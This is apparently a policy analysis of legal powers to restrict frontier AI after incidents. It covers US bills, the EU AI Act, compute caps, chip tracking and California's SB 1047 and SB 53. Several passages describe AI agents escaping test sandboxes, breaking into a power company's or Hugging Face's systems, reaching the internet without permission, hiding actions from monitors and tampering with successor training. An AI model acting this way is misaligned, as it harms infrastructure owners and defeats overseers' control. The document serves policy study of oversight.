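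The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without waiting for a final version. In this respect the bill protects companies better than the FRONTIER Act does. But the order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions under which the Secretary must lift it. The fine for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for breaking the bill's other rules.

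The bill's routine duties may matter more than its emergency power. Homeland Security would have to require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. When writing those rules, it would have to consider a graduated "deployment-corrections framework", a term used by O'Brien and colleagues. The options include slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities and moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. Officials would also have to consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

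The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws count as exceptions only if they refer to that section, and the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security could argue that its orders rest on a past incident, not a future risk. But in the most serious cases it would be acting on both, and the developer could ask a court to declare the order unenforceable. Congress could fix this by adding a cross-reference between the bills.

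### The European power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the act's disclosure rules.

The Commission must consider the measure "necessary and appropriate", and EU law also requires it to act proportionately, but it does not have to show that an incident has occurred or that a danger is imminent. The article sets a more specific condition for the milder step of requiring a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can take that step only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

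The procedure is more flexible than the American ones, but it has no emergency timetable. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can then make the developer's promises legally binding instead of restricting the model. This process suits a slow problem, such as a model with weak safeguards against misuse, but officials would want a deadline in hours if a model were attacking hospitals.

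The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model also concerns its availability on the market. A developer could comply fully by cutting off European customers while its own staff kept using the model. The FRONTIER Act is stronger here because it expressly covers internal use and development.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days later.

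Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed his order on voluntary government access to models before release. The order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, while an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The order covers models whose hacking abilities reach a classified threshold. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a review of policy in Washington, says the government is to develop classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify. A developer may therefore be unable to tell whether its model is covered.

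Although the order disclaims mandatory licensing, a voluntary review works much like a licence if companies that decline it can expect an export-control order. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

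Export controls are a poor tool for banning deployment after an incident. Congress designed them to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign countries and foreign nationals, not to stop the use of a model that is dangerous wherever it runs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but it could not ask a judge to decide whether the government had acted reasonably.

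The episode shows that the government can act quickly, and a Commerce Secretary who feared an attack might welcome any power that worked. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have had to tell Anthropic what would end the restriction and give Congress its reasons within three days. But a provisional order can last 45 days, so a 19-day suspension could still have ended before any court reviewed it.

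Passing the FRONTIER Act might not prevent a repeat either. Its exclusivity clause applies only when officials act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If they gave another reason, such as keeping a model from foreign spies, they could still use export controls. A judge could question the stated reason, but the company would first need evidence of the real one.

Some members of Congress want to replace the informal licensing system with an open one. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, a developer could generally deploy a model only after implementing the National Security Agency's recommendations, though MeriTalk notes that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its review deadline. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed going further. Under her plan, AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every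 ten years, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under either plan, a company would at least know in advance whose permission it needs.

### An incident during internal testing

Suppose both bills are law as written and the offices they create are running. The developer of the invented 69-day model has not released it, but about 300 of the developer's staff use it to write code. On Monday 3 May 2027, the developer starts testing the model's hacking skills in a sandbox. That night the model escapes, enters the control network of a regional electricity company and installs a program that could disconnect the company's substations, but does not disconnect any. The developer's staff discover this at noon on Wednesday and stop the test.

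The Commerce Secretary could probably issue an order on Wednesday afternoon. The program is still in place, and a long regional power cut could injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The order could stop all hacking tests and cut off the model's internet access but let staff keep using it to write code.

If the two companies have removed the program and the developer has isolated the model by Friday, the Secretary might no longer be able to show a present risk. The developer would then have avoided an order by fixing the problem. That is a good result if the fix works, so the Secretary should ask the verifier to check the fix before accepting it.

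Homeland Security probably could not issue an order, because the incident began in a structured test and the model is unreleased and has earned no revenue. Broadband Breakfast raises the same doubts about the Hugging Face break-in. Small changes to the facts would change these conclusions.

| What happened | FRONTIER Act order | Kill Switch Act order |
|---|---|---|
| The model escapes a test and can still cut the power | Yes | Probably not |
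| The same, but the developer has removed the danger | Probably not | Probably not |
| The model escapes a test and only reads public websites | No | Probably not |
| Staff are using the unreleased model to write code when it enters the network | Yes, while the danger lasts | Doubtful, because the model is unreleased |
| A customer is using a released model when it enters the network | Yes, while the danger lasts | Yes, even after the danger has passed |
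| A released model hides a harmless action from its monitors | No | Yes, but only a proportionate one |

The last two rows assume that the released model meets the Kill Switch Act's cost and revenue tests. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to unreleased models and future danger, while the Kill Switch Act covers less severe misbehavior by products already on sale. A single law could cover both by allowing mild orders after any confirmed loss of control and reserving suspension for catastrophic risk. It should treat an escape from a test like any other escape.

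Neither order would have stopped the model on Monday night. The developer did not know about the escape until Wednesday, and the FRONTIER Act would give it until noon on Saturday to report the incident to the Under Secretary. If the developer reported at the deadline and the Secretary signed an order within an hour, the order would still come more than four days after the escape. OpenAI took even longer to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

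Government orders are therefore mainly a way to prevent a second incident. Stopping the first depends on the developer, and some of the developer's response has to be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic restrictions where people would react too slowly, similar to nuclear reactors that shut down when sensors detect abnormal readings. They also describe Toyota's "Andon cord", which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

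An AI company could follow both examples. A model that contacted an unapproved server would lose its network connection at once, and any on-call engineer could end a test without asking a manager. False alarms would waste some computing time, but that loss is small enough to accept in a test of hacking skills.

The FRONTIER Act does not require a shutdown capability of this kind. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to shut a system down, but it probably doesn't cover unreleased models, which are the ones most likely to be in a sandbox. Congress should apply this requirement to every frontier model from the start of training.

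### When anyone can download the weights

Suppose the company had published the model's weights in April. By May, thousands of people would have copies, and no order could get them back. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their measures are "largely unenforceable" for models with published weights, because the developer no longer controls access. The EU's power to recall a model has the same limit in practice.

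The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model, but the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights and runs them independently. The Secretary could try to issue a separate order against a company that had fine-tuned the weights, if it counted as a frontier developer. The Secretary could not issue an order against a company that only ran the weights, because it would have trained nothing.

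An order could still require the developer to remove its download page and stop work on the next version. That would slow the spread, mostly among people who make little effort to find a copy. The government could also warn likely targets, such as electricity companies, and help them fix the flaws that the model exploits. Theft of an unreleased model's weights would create the same problem, except that fewer people would have copies at first.

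The best time to restrict an open-weight model is before publication. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block release of the weights while the company kept offering the model through its own servers, where the company could still cut off users. But the bill requires a transparency report only before or at release, so officials might first hear of the plan on the day the weights went online. Developers should have to notify the regulator and submit their latest test results at least 30 days before publishing a frontier model's weights. They would not need permission, but the Secretary would have time to issue an order while it could still have an effect.

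## How could limits on computing power be added after an incident?

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would stop a named model and versions derived from it, but the developer could still use its chips. Suppose the Commerce Secretary suspends the invented model on 5 May 2027, after its break-in at the electricity company. The next day, the developer could start training a new model from scratch on the same 100,000 chips, with the same methods and the same insecure sandbox. The Secretary would need a separate finding to stop that run, and a model on its first day of training could hardly pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

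A compute control would fill this gap by limiting how a developer may use its computing power, whichever model it is working on. The limit could apply to one developer whose safeguards have failed, or to the whole industry. An industry-wide limit makes sense only if other developers probably share the fault, and even then a narrower measure may be enough. For example, the hacks by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models in 2026 all began in tests that one contractor ran. Suspending those tests would have dealt with the shared problem without stopping anyone's training.

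No federal statute expressly lets an official limit American developers' computing power after an incident. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would not change this for the industry as a whole, because orders under them would apply to particular models or systems.

### Why governments can regulate computing power

Unlike a model's weights, a data centre can't be copied, and AI chips come from a very short supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Cooperating governments could therefore count new chips as they left the factory or, in an emergency, halt production.

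Chips already in use are harder to track. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters the size of the hypothetical one.

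Large clusters are hard to hide, though. Researchers usually measure their size in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, like the chips in the invented cluster. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single open study for the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. Its image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. The invented cluster would draw about 100 megawatts, so its owner would struggle to conceal it.

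### A cap on the size of a run

A compute cap limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would stop the hypothetical run on day 29, with about 42% of pre-training done. The regulator would check the developer's count against cloud invoices or the cluster's logs, which should show about 69 million chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations at this cluster's efficiency. The developer would keep the partly trained model, and if it were already dangerous, officials would need a separate order covering it.

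A limit on the number of chips is much weaker. If officials let the developer use only half its chips, the run takes 139 days instead of 69 and still finishes. With a tenth of the chips it takes 694 days.

Few companies would start a 694-day run today, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that the longest worthwhile run at current rates of progress is about four and a half months, almost exactly the length of the half-speed run. But Rahman calculates that runs of about two years would become worthwhile if strict international limits slowed the whole field. A chip limit may therefore deter a developer more when it applies only to that developer than when it applies to the whole industry.

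Developers could evade a cap, like a reporting threshold, by splitting a run among companies or training a small model on a large one's outputs. Better training methods also weaken a fixed cap, even if everyone obeys it. Rahman uses an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that training becomes about three times as efficient each year.

| Years after the cap starts | What 10²⁶ operations could achieve, in today's operations | Cap needed to hold capabilities at today's level |
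|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

Progress at the leading companies may now be faster than this 2024 estimate, because AI is speeding up their research. But a cap would slow the experiments that produce better methods. Rahman assumes that methods would improve by 50% a year under tight restrictions. After two years at that rate, 10²⁶ operations would achieve only as much as 2.25 × 10²⁶ did at the start.

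Repeatedly lowering the cap is the obvious remedy, but it would subject many more companies to the limit. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations costs about $5 million. A cap is therefore better suited to an emergency of a few months than to permanent regulation. However, four proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set lasting caps, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The invented cluster would reach the lowest cap in seven hours and the highest in 289 days.

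### A freeze on new large runs

Under a freeze, nobody may start a training run above a certain size until officials lift the freeze. A freeze takes less monitoring than a cap, because the regulator needs to know only which runs have begun, not how far each has got. It also suits an incident whose cause investigators don't yet understand.

It is difficult to decide which training runs count as new. The invented model finished pre-training on 21 March, so a freeze on new runs in May would not stop the developer from giving it more reinforcement learning. Developers that expected a freeze would also hurry to start their next run. A freeze should therefore limit further training of existing models as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations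 and set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that predate the treaty. The invented cluster would reach the 10²³ limit in 42 minutes.

A short freeze would be expensive, but developers could bear it. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving the hypothetical cluster idle costs $4.8 million a day, or $144 million for 30 days. The actual loss would be smaller, because the developer could use the chips to serve customers during the freeze. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they could resume an interrupted run from the latest copy.

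A freeze on construction would work much more slowly. In March, Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation. This would limit developers' computing power in later years, but it would leave the hypothetical cluster running after an incident.

### Licences for clusters

A government could also require a licence to operate any cluster above a certain capacity, on condition that the owner keeps logs and admits inspectors. After an incident, it could add conditions for one owner or all of them, such as a ban on training, and cut power to the cluster if an owner refused to comply. Koopmanschap and Barten describe several ways to check compliance without a shutdown, including tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning part of a declared training job to see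 whether it gives the same result.

The threshold for registering clusters has to be well below the size of the clusters that worry officials. The US reporting rule that lapsed in January 2025 applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The invented cluster can perform at most exactly 10²⁰, so it might have escaped the rule. Even if the rule had covered it, the developer could have divided the chips between two sites and reported neither. Scher and colleagues would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a threshold over 6,000 times lower.

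Developers might still evade that threshold through distributed training, in which many small sites train one model over the internet. Each site trains its own copy for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of the changes, average them and continue. Rahman modelled an evader that keeps every site at or below 16 H100s, uses ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, and has about two years.

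| Limit evaded | Sites | Cost of hardware | Size of an efficient run that gives an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ operations (US threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training leaves an enforcement gap at every existing threshold. The gap is serious at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations but much less so at 10²⁶. An evader would need about 75,000 chips to reach 10²⁶, and the model would be no better than one from an efficient run using a fifth of the operations. At the invented cluster's efficiency, about 3,900 chips in one building could perform 10²⁶ operations in the same two years. The forecast for 10²⁶ is uncertain because the largest published distributed run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 200 times fewer. Distributed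 methods are also improving, and an evader that could use larger sites would lose much less efficiency.

Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a small site hold a large model. The memory rule would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites mean more technicians, any of whom might report the operation. Rahman suggests paying informants a share of the resulting fine, as the US securities regulator does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer such rewards for reports of illegal chip exports, but not of illegal training.

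### Customer checks by cloud providers

In a 2023 GovAI paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must before moving large sums. Providers would verify who was renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records and alert the government to high-risk customers. After an incident, a provider could cut off a named customer within minutes, without waiting for an on-site inspection.

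US policy has since moved towards such checks, but mainly to keep American chips from foreign rivals. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, that requires overseas data centres serving companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face case-by-case licensing.

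Before this rule, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one in a third country. The Commerce Department had not treated cloud services as exports for nearly twenty years (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The House voted 369 to 22 in January to let the department regulate remote access as it does physical exports. The Senate had not passed that bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and the bill lapses in early January unless Congress enacts it. Without the bill, the new rule might be harder to defend in court, because a company could argue that existing export law does not cover rented computing.

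NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has added its own check and will no longer sell chips to firms that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. A firm with 200,000 chips could still rent 100,000 to them, enough for the hypothetical training run.

A customer can also hide behind shell companies or split a run among several providers. Training a small model on the invented model's outputs takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4.2 million chip-hours at the same efficiency. Ten providers could each supply a tenth of that by renting out 1,000 chips for 17 days, and none would see a run of frontier size. The regulator would have to combine their records to notice the full run. Customer checks are weakest against the largest developers, some of which own their data centres or the cloud company itself. Those developers need a cluster licence or direct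 reporting instead.

### Location checks and export rules

Export rules limit who may receive a chip, but a buyer can resell it. Location checks would show the authorities where it went. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message to which only that chip can reply correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 30 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not nearer.

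Knowing where chips are doesn't by itself stop a training run. A related proposal, offline licensing, would make each chip stop working unless the authority regularly renewed its digital licence. After an incident, officials could let the licences of one developer's training cluster expire. Another mechanism would restrict fast communication to approved groups of chips, which would block much distributed training. Both mechanisms would also let the authority, or a hacker who broke into its systems, disable chips that hospitals or banks depend on, so licences should cover specialised training clusters first.

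These methods are years away from covering most chips. Rahman points out that current hardware lacks the mechanisms and that manufacturers can add them later only if the chips already have suitable firmware. An evader could also combine new, tracked chips with older ones. A requirement that covered only Nvidia would miss a growing share of the market. Nvidia now accounts for 39% of the leading AI developers' agreements for future computing, down from over 80% in 2023–2025, according to a JPMorgan estimate cited by NDTV Profit, because the developers are turning to their own chips and other suppliers.

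Until then, enforcement depends on sales records and investigators. The share of Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after export controls began, according to the same report, and the company stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. A billing address does not show where a chip ended up, so the rise does not prove smuggling. The Associated Press reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill.

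### Limits on running a model

Officials may worry more about how many copies of the current model are running than about the next model. They could limit the number of chips a developer uses to run it, or the share of computing power that goes to AI agents doing research inside the company.

Such a limit would do little to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents took part in that test. If 1,200 copies of the invented model each produce 100 tokens a second, at about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, they need 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the invented cluster's efficiency, 600 chips can supply that, which is 0.6% of the cluster. Running a model is usually less efficient than training it, but even several times as many chips would be a small fraction of the cluster. A limit low enough to rule out such an attack would close most commercial services.

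A limit on running a model is more useful against dangers that grow with scale. The whole cluster could run 200,000 such agents. If they were writing and testing the code for the next model, cutting their number to 20,000 might give the company's staff time to review the work. This limit would suit an incident in which a model had tampered with its successor's training and nobody yet knew how much damage it had done.

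The developer would apply the limit through the software that assigns jobs to chips, and the independent verifier would check the software's records. Outside measurements would help less because models also generate text during much of reinforcement learning, so training can look like ordinary use. The developer could also run more agents within the limit by switching to a smaller model. With a tenth of the parameters, the same chips could run ten times as many agents.

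### What has to exist before the incident

A control that relies on records can't start until somebody has collected them.

| Control | Who would enforce it | What officials need beforehand | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a run | AI regulator | A running count of each run's operations | Better training methods |
| Freeze on new runs | AI regulator | A list of runs under way | Presenting a new run as a continuation |
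| Cluster licences | Licensing authority and inspectors | A register of clusters and a right of entry | Many small sites |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers and the Commerce Department | Verified identities and usage records | Shell companies, or owning the chips |
| Location checks and chip licences | Chip makers and the Commerce Department | Support in the chips' hardware or firmware | Older chips |
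| Limits on running models | AI regulator and independent verifier | Records of how many copies run, where and for what | Smaller models |

The training reports proposed earlier would supply much of this information. The notice filed before a run gives its dates, planned compute, number of chips and location, and each update gives the number of operations used so far. If every developer had filed them, an official could list all the large American runs on the afternoon of 5 May 2027 and see how far along each one was. Monthly reports on internal use would show where agents could edit training code. Without these reports, officials would have to telephone the companies and rely on what they were told.

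Training reports do not cover clusters that are idle or doing other work, so a register of clusters is still necessary. The United States has had no register since the 2023 executive order ended. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure statements would list companies, owners and contacts, but not clusters. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, comes closer. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would require a plan that includes proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud inputs. The Senate has not debated the bill on the floor, and it lapses in January.

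Congress would also have to put one agency in charge. The Commerce Department is the natural choice because it already administers chip export controls and would receive reports under the FRONTIER Act. If Homeland Security received incident reports under a separate law, Congress should require it to share them with Commerce the same day.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The broadest restriction now before Congress would not depend on an incident. Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also includes any system that someone could easily modify to match or exceed human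 performance.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

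The most detailed criticism concerns the bill's list of six "precursor" traits. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Reason also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

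Two weeks before the bill appeared, *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) argued that there is no agreed test for superintelligence, that existing laws against hacking and fraud already cover the real harms, and that China would ignore an American ban. The bill does define superintelligence, but the definition would be difficult to apply because models already surpass most people at some tasks and fail at others.

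Supporters answer that waiting for proof is the greater danger. Sanders told reporters he would rather be "called an alarmist" than neglect the danger, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, though the DeepMind engineer spoke only for himself. On China, the sponsors say the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

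The bill's coverage of today's models is a strong objection to its prison sentences but a weak one to its pause, which is meant to affect those models. A researcher who could go to prison for possessing a system needs to know which systems are covered, and defining a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence is too vague to tell them. The sponsors' summary gives no compute limit. A pause on training runs above a stated number of operations would be much easier to obey and enforce, even if officials needed a separate power for smaller models with dangerous abilities.

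Casar has since suggested a shorter bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and called it a priority for the next Congress. Enforcing such a ban would require records of how much computing power a company's agents use for research and how much of that research people review. Limiting the size of training runs would not be enough, because the agents could keep improving training methods between runs.

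Congress is very unlikely to pass the full bill before it lapses in January. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He was using the word to mean AI in general, but he had already dismissed calls for a pause.

### Developers in other countries

An American freeze would apply to companies in the United States and perhaps, through export rules, to some users of American chips abroad. It would not stop a foreign developer that already had its own chips. If the freeze lasted three months, such a developer could gain up to three months on its American rivals. That may be acceptable after a serious incident, but it gives officials a reason to keep freezes short and seek matching measures in other countries.

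Governments will not match a freeze for long if they suspect others of cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: stopping forbidden work at known sites, keeping new chips from reaching secret ones, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government concealed it. The invented cluster is at the top of that range, so a treaty could probably limit the largest runs with some confidence. A ban at 10²⁴ operations would be much harder to verify.

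Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what either would do after finding a violation. Rahman recommends inspections at short notice and cites US and Russian visits to each other's nuclear sites, which a treaty allowed up to 18 times a year. AI inspections would be harder to negotiate because they could reveal a company's training methods. Inspectors might begin by counting chips and measuring power use, without seeing the code.

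The United States and China have only begun to discuss such matters. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he gave no details. Neither government has announced any limit on computing power or any way to verify one.

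The incident channel could still make a freeze easier to coordinate. A government that stopped large training runs after an escape could tell the other government when the freeze began, what size of run it covered and when it would end, and describe the fault that caused the escape. The other government could then check its own developers for the same fault, whether or not it agreed to a freeze. The two governments should agree on the format of that message now and rehearse sending it, because during an incident they would have only hours to decide what to share.

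## Should the power to restrict be enacted before an incident or after one?

No legislature can pass a law in the few hours after an AI system escapes, so officials can respond only with powers they already hold. People who want developers to disclose more disagree about whether to create those powers in advance.

Some would require disclosure now and leave restrictions to a later law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's SB 53 because disclosure produces evidence for later rules, but they say the law should not be "the final chapter". Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is more sceptical of regulation in general. He would support incident reports, secure training environments and short delays for testing, but he doubts that a pause on self-improving AI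 would mean much until someone defines it.

Others want disclosure plus a restriction power that officials can use only after a trigger occurs. The FRONTIER Act follows this design, and King likes it because the Commerce Department would step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu compares his bill to car crash testing. Companies build what they like, he says, but someone must be able to shut down a model that turns out to be dangerous. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, told Mission Local that in national security "you don't wait for an attack". The EU already has such a power in Article 93 of its AI Act.

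A third group would restrict developers from the start. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence and Jayapal's plan for federal charters both take this approach. Their supporters fear that it may be too late to act after the first disaster. California's Legislature passed a milder version in 2024.

### California's two laws

State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have required developers, before training began, to have strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative the developer controlled. It would also have prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Cloud companies would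 have needed the ability to shut down a customer's computing. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have asked a court for one.

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied that companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

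Newsom had asked three academics to lead a study of what California should do instead. Their report, published in June 2025, gave the state's AI policy the phrase "trust but verify." In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended that companies publish information about their models and safety practices, and that outsiders check it. They endorsed no particular bill, but they argued that lawmakers need not wait for harm, noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They placed loss of control among the risks with unclear but growing evidence, and reported that this evidence had grown in the three months since their draft.

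SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, required developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but not to undergo audits or maintain a shutdown capability. It also kept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom signed a law with the same focus on large models that he had criticised in SB 1047 a year earlier. This suggests that he objected more to the burden of the earlier bill's duties than to its choice of models.

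In the first major test of SB 53, state officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has since called for strengthening SB 53. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning instead.

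### Would SB 1047 have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have applied, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The text mostly supports him, although some of its strongest duties would not have applied.

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model behind the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the bill would probably have covered both.

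A developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. Both happened in July, and the definition had no exception for tests. But an incident counted only if it also "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it. That argument seems weak, because the agents held working passwords to another company's servers, but a court might have accepted it.

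If the 72-hour reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due two days after the company told the public. An earlier report would have been more useful. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission. If that counted as a critical failure of controls that raised the risk, the attorney general would have heard of it about six weeks before the attack, but it is harder to argue that this first sighting met the definition.

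The shutdown duty would have applied too, since it began before training. But OpenAI could already stop its tests, and it began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, after an alert led it to investigate what the agents were doing. SB 1047 might have prompted an earlier stop by requiring a developer to describe in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown. OpenAI would have written its own list of conditions, but if it had included unauthorised internet access, staff would have had a written reason to stop in May.

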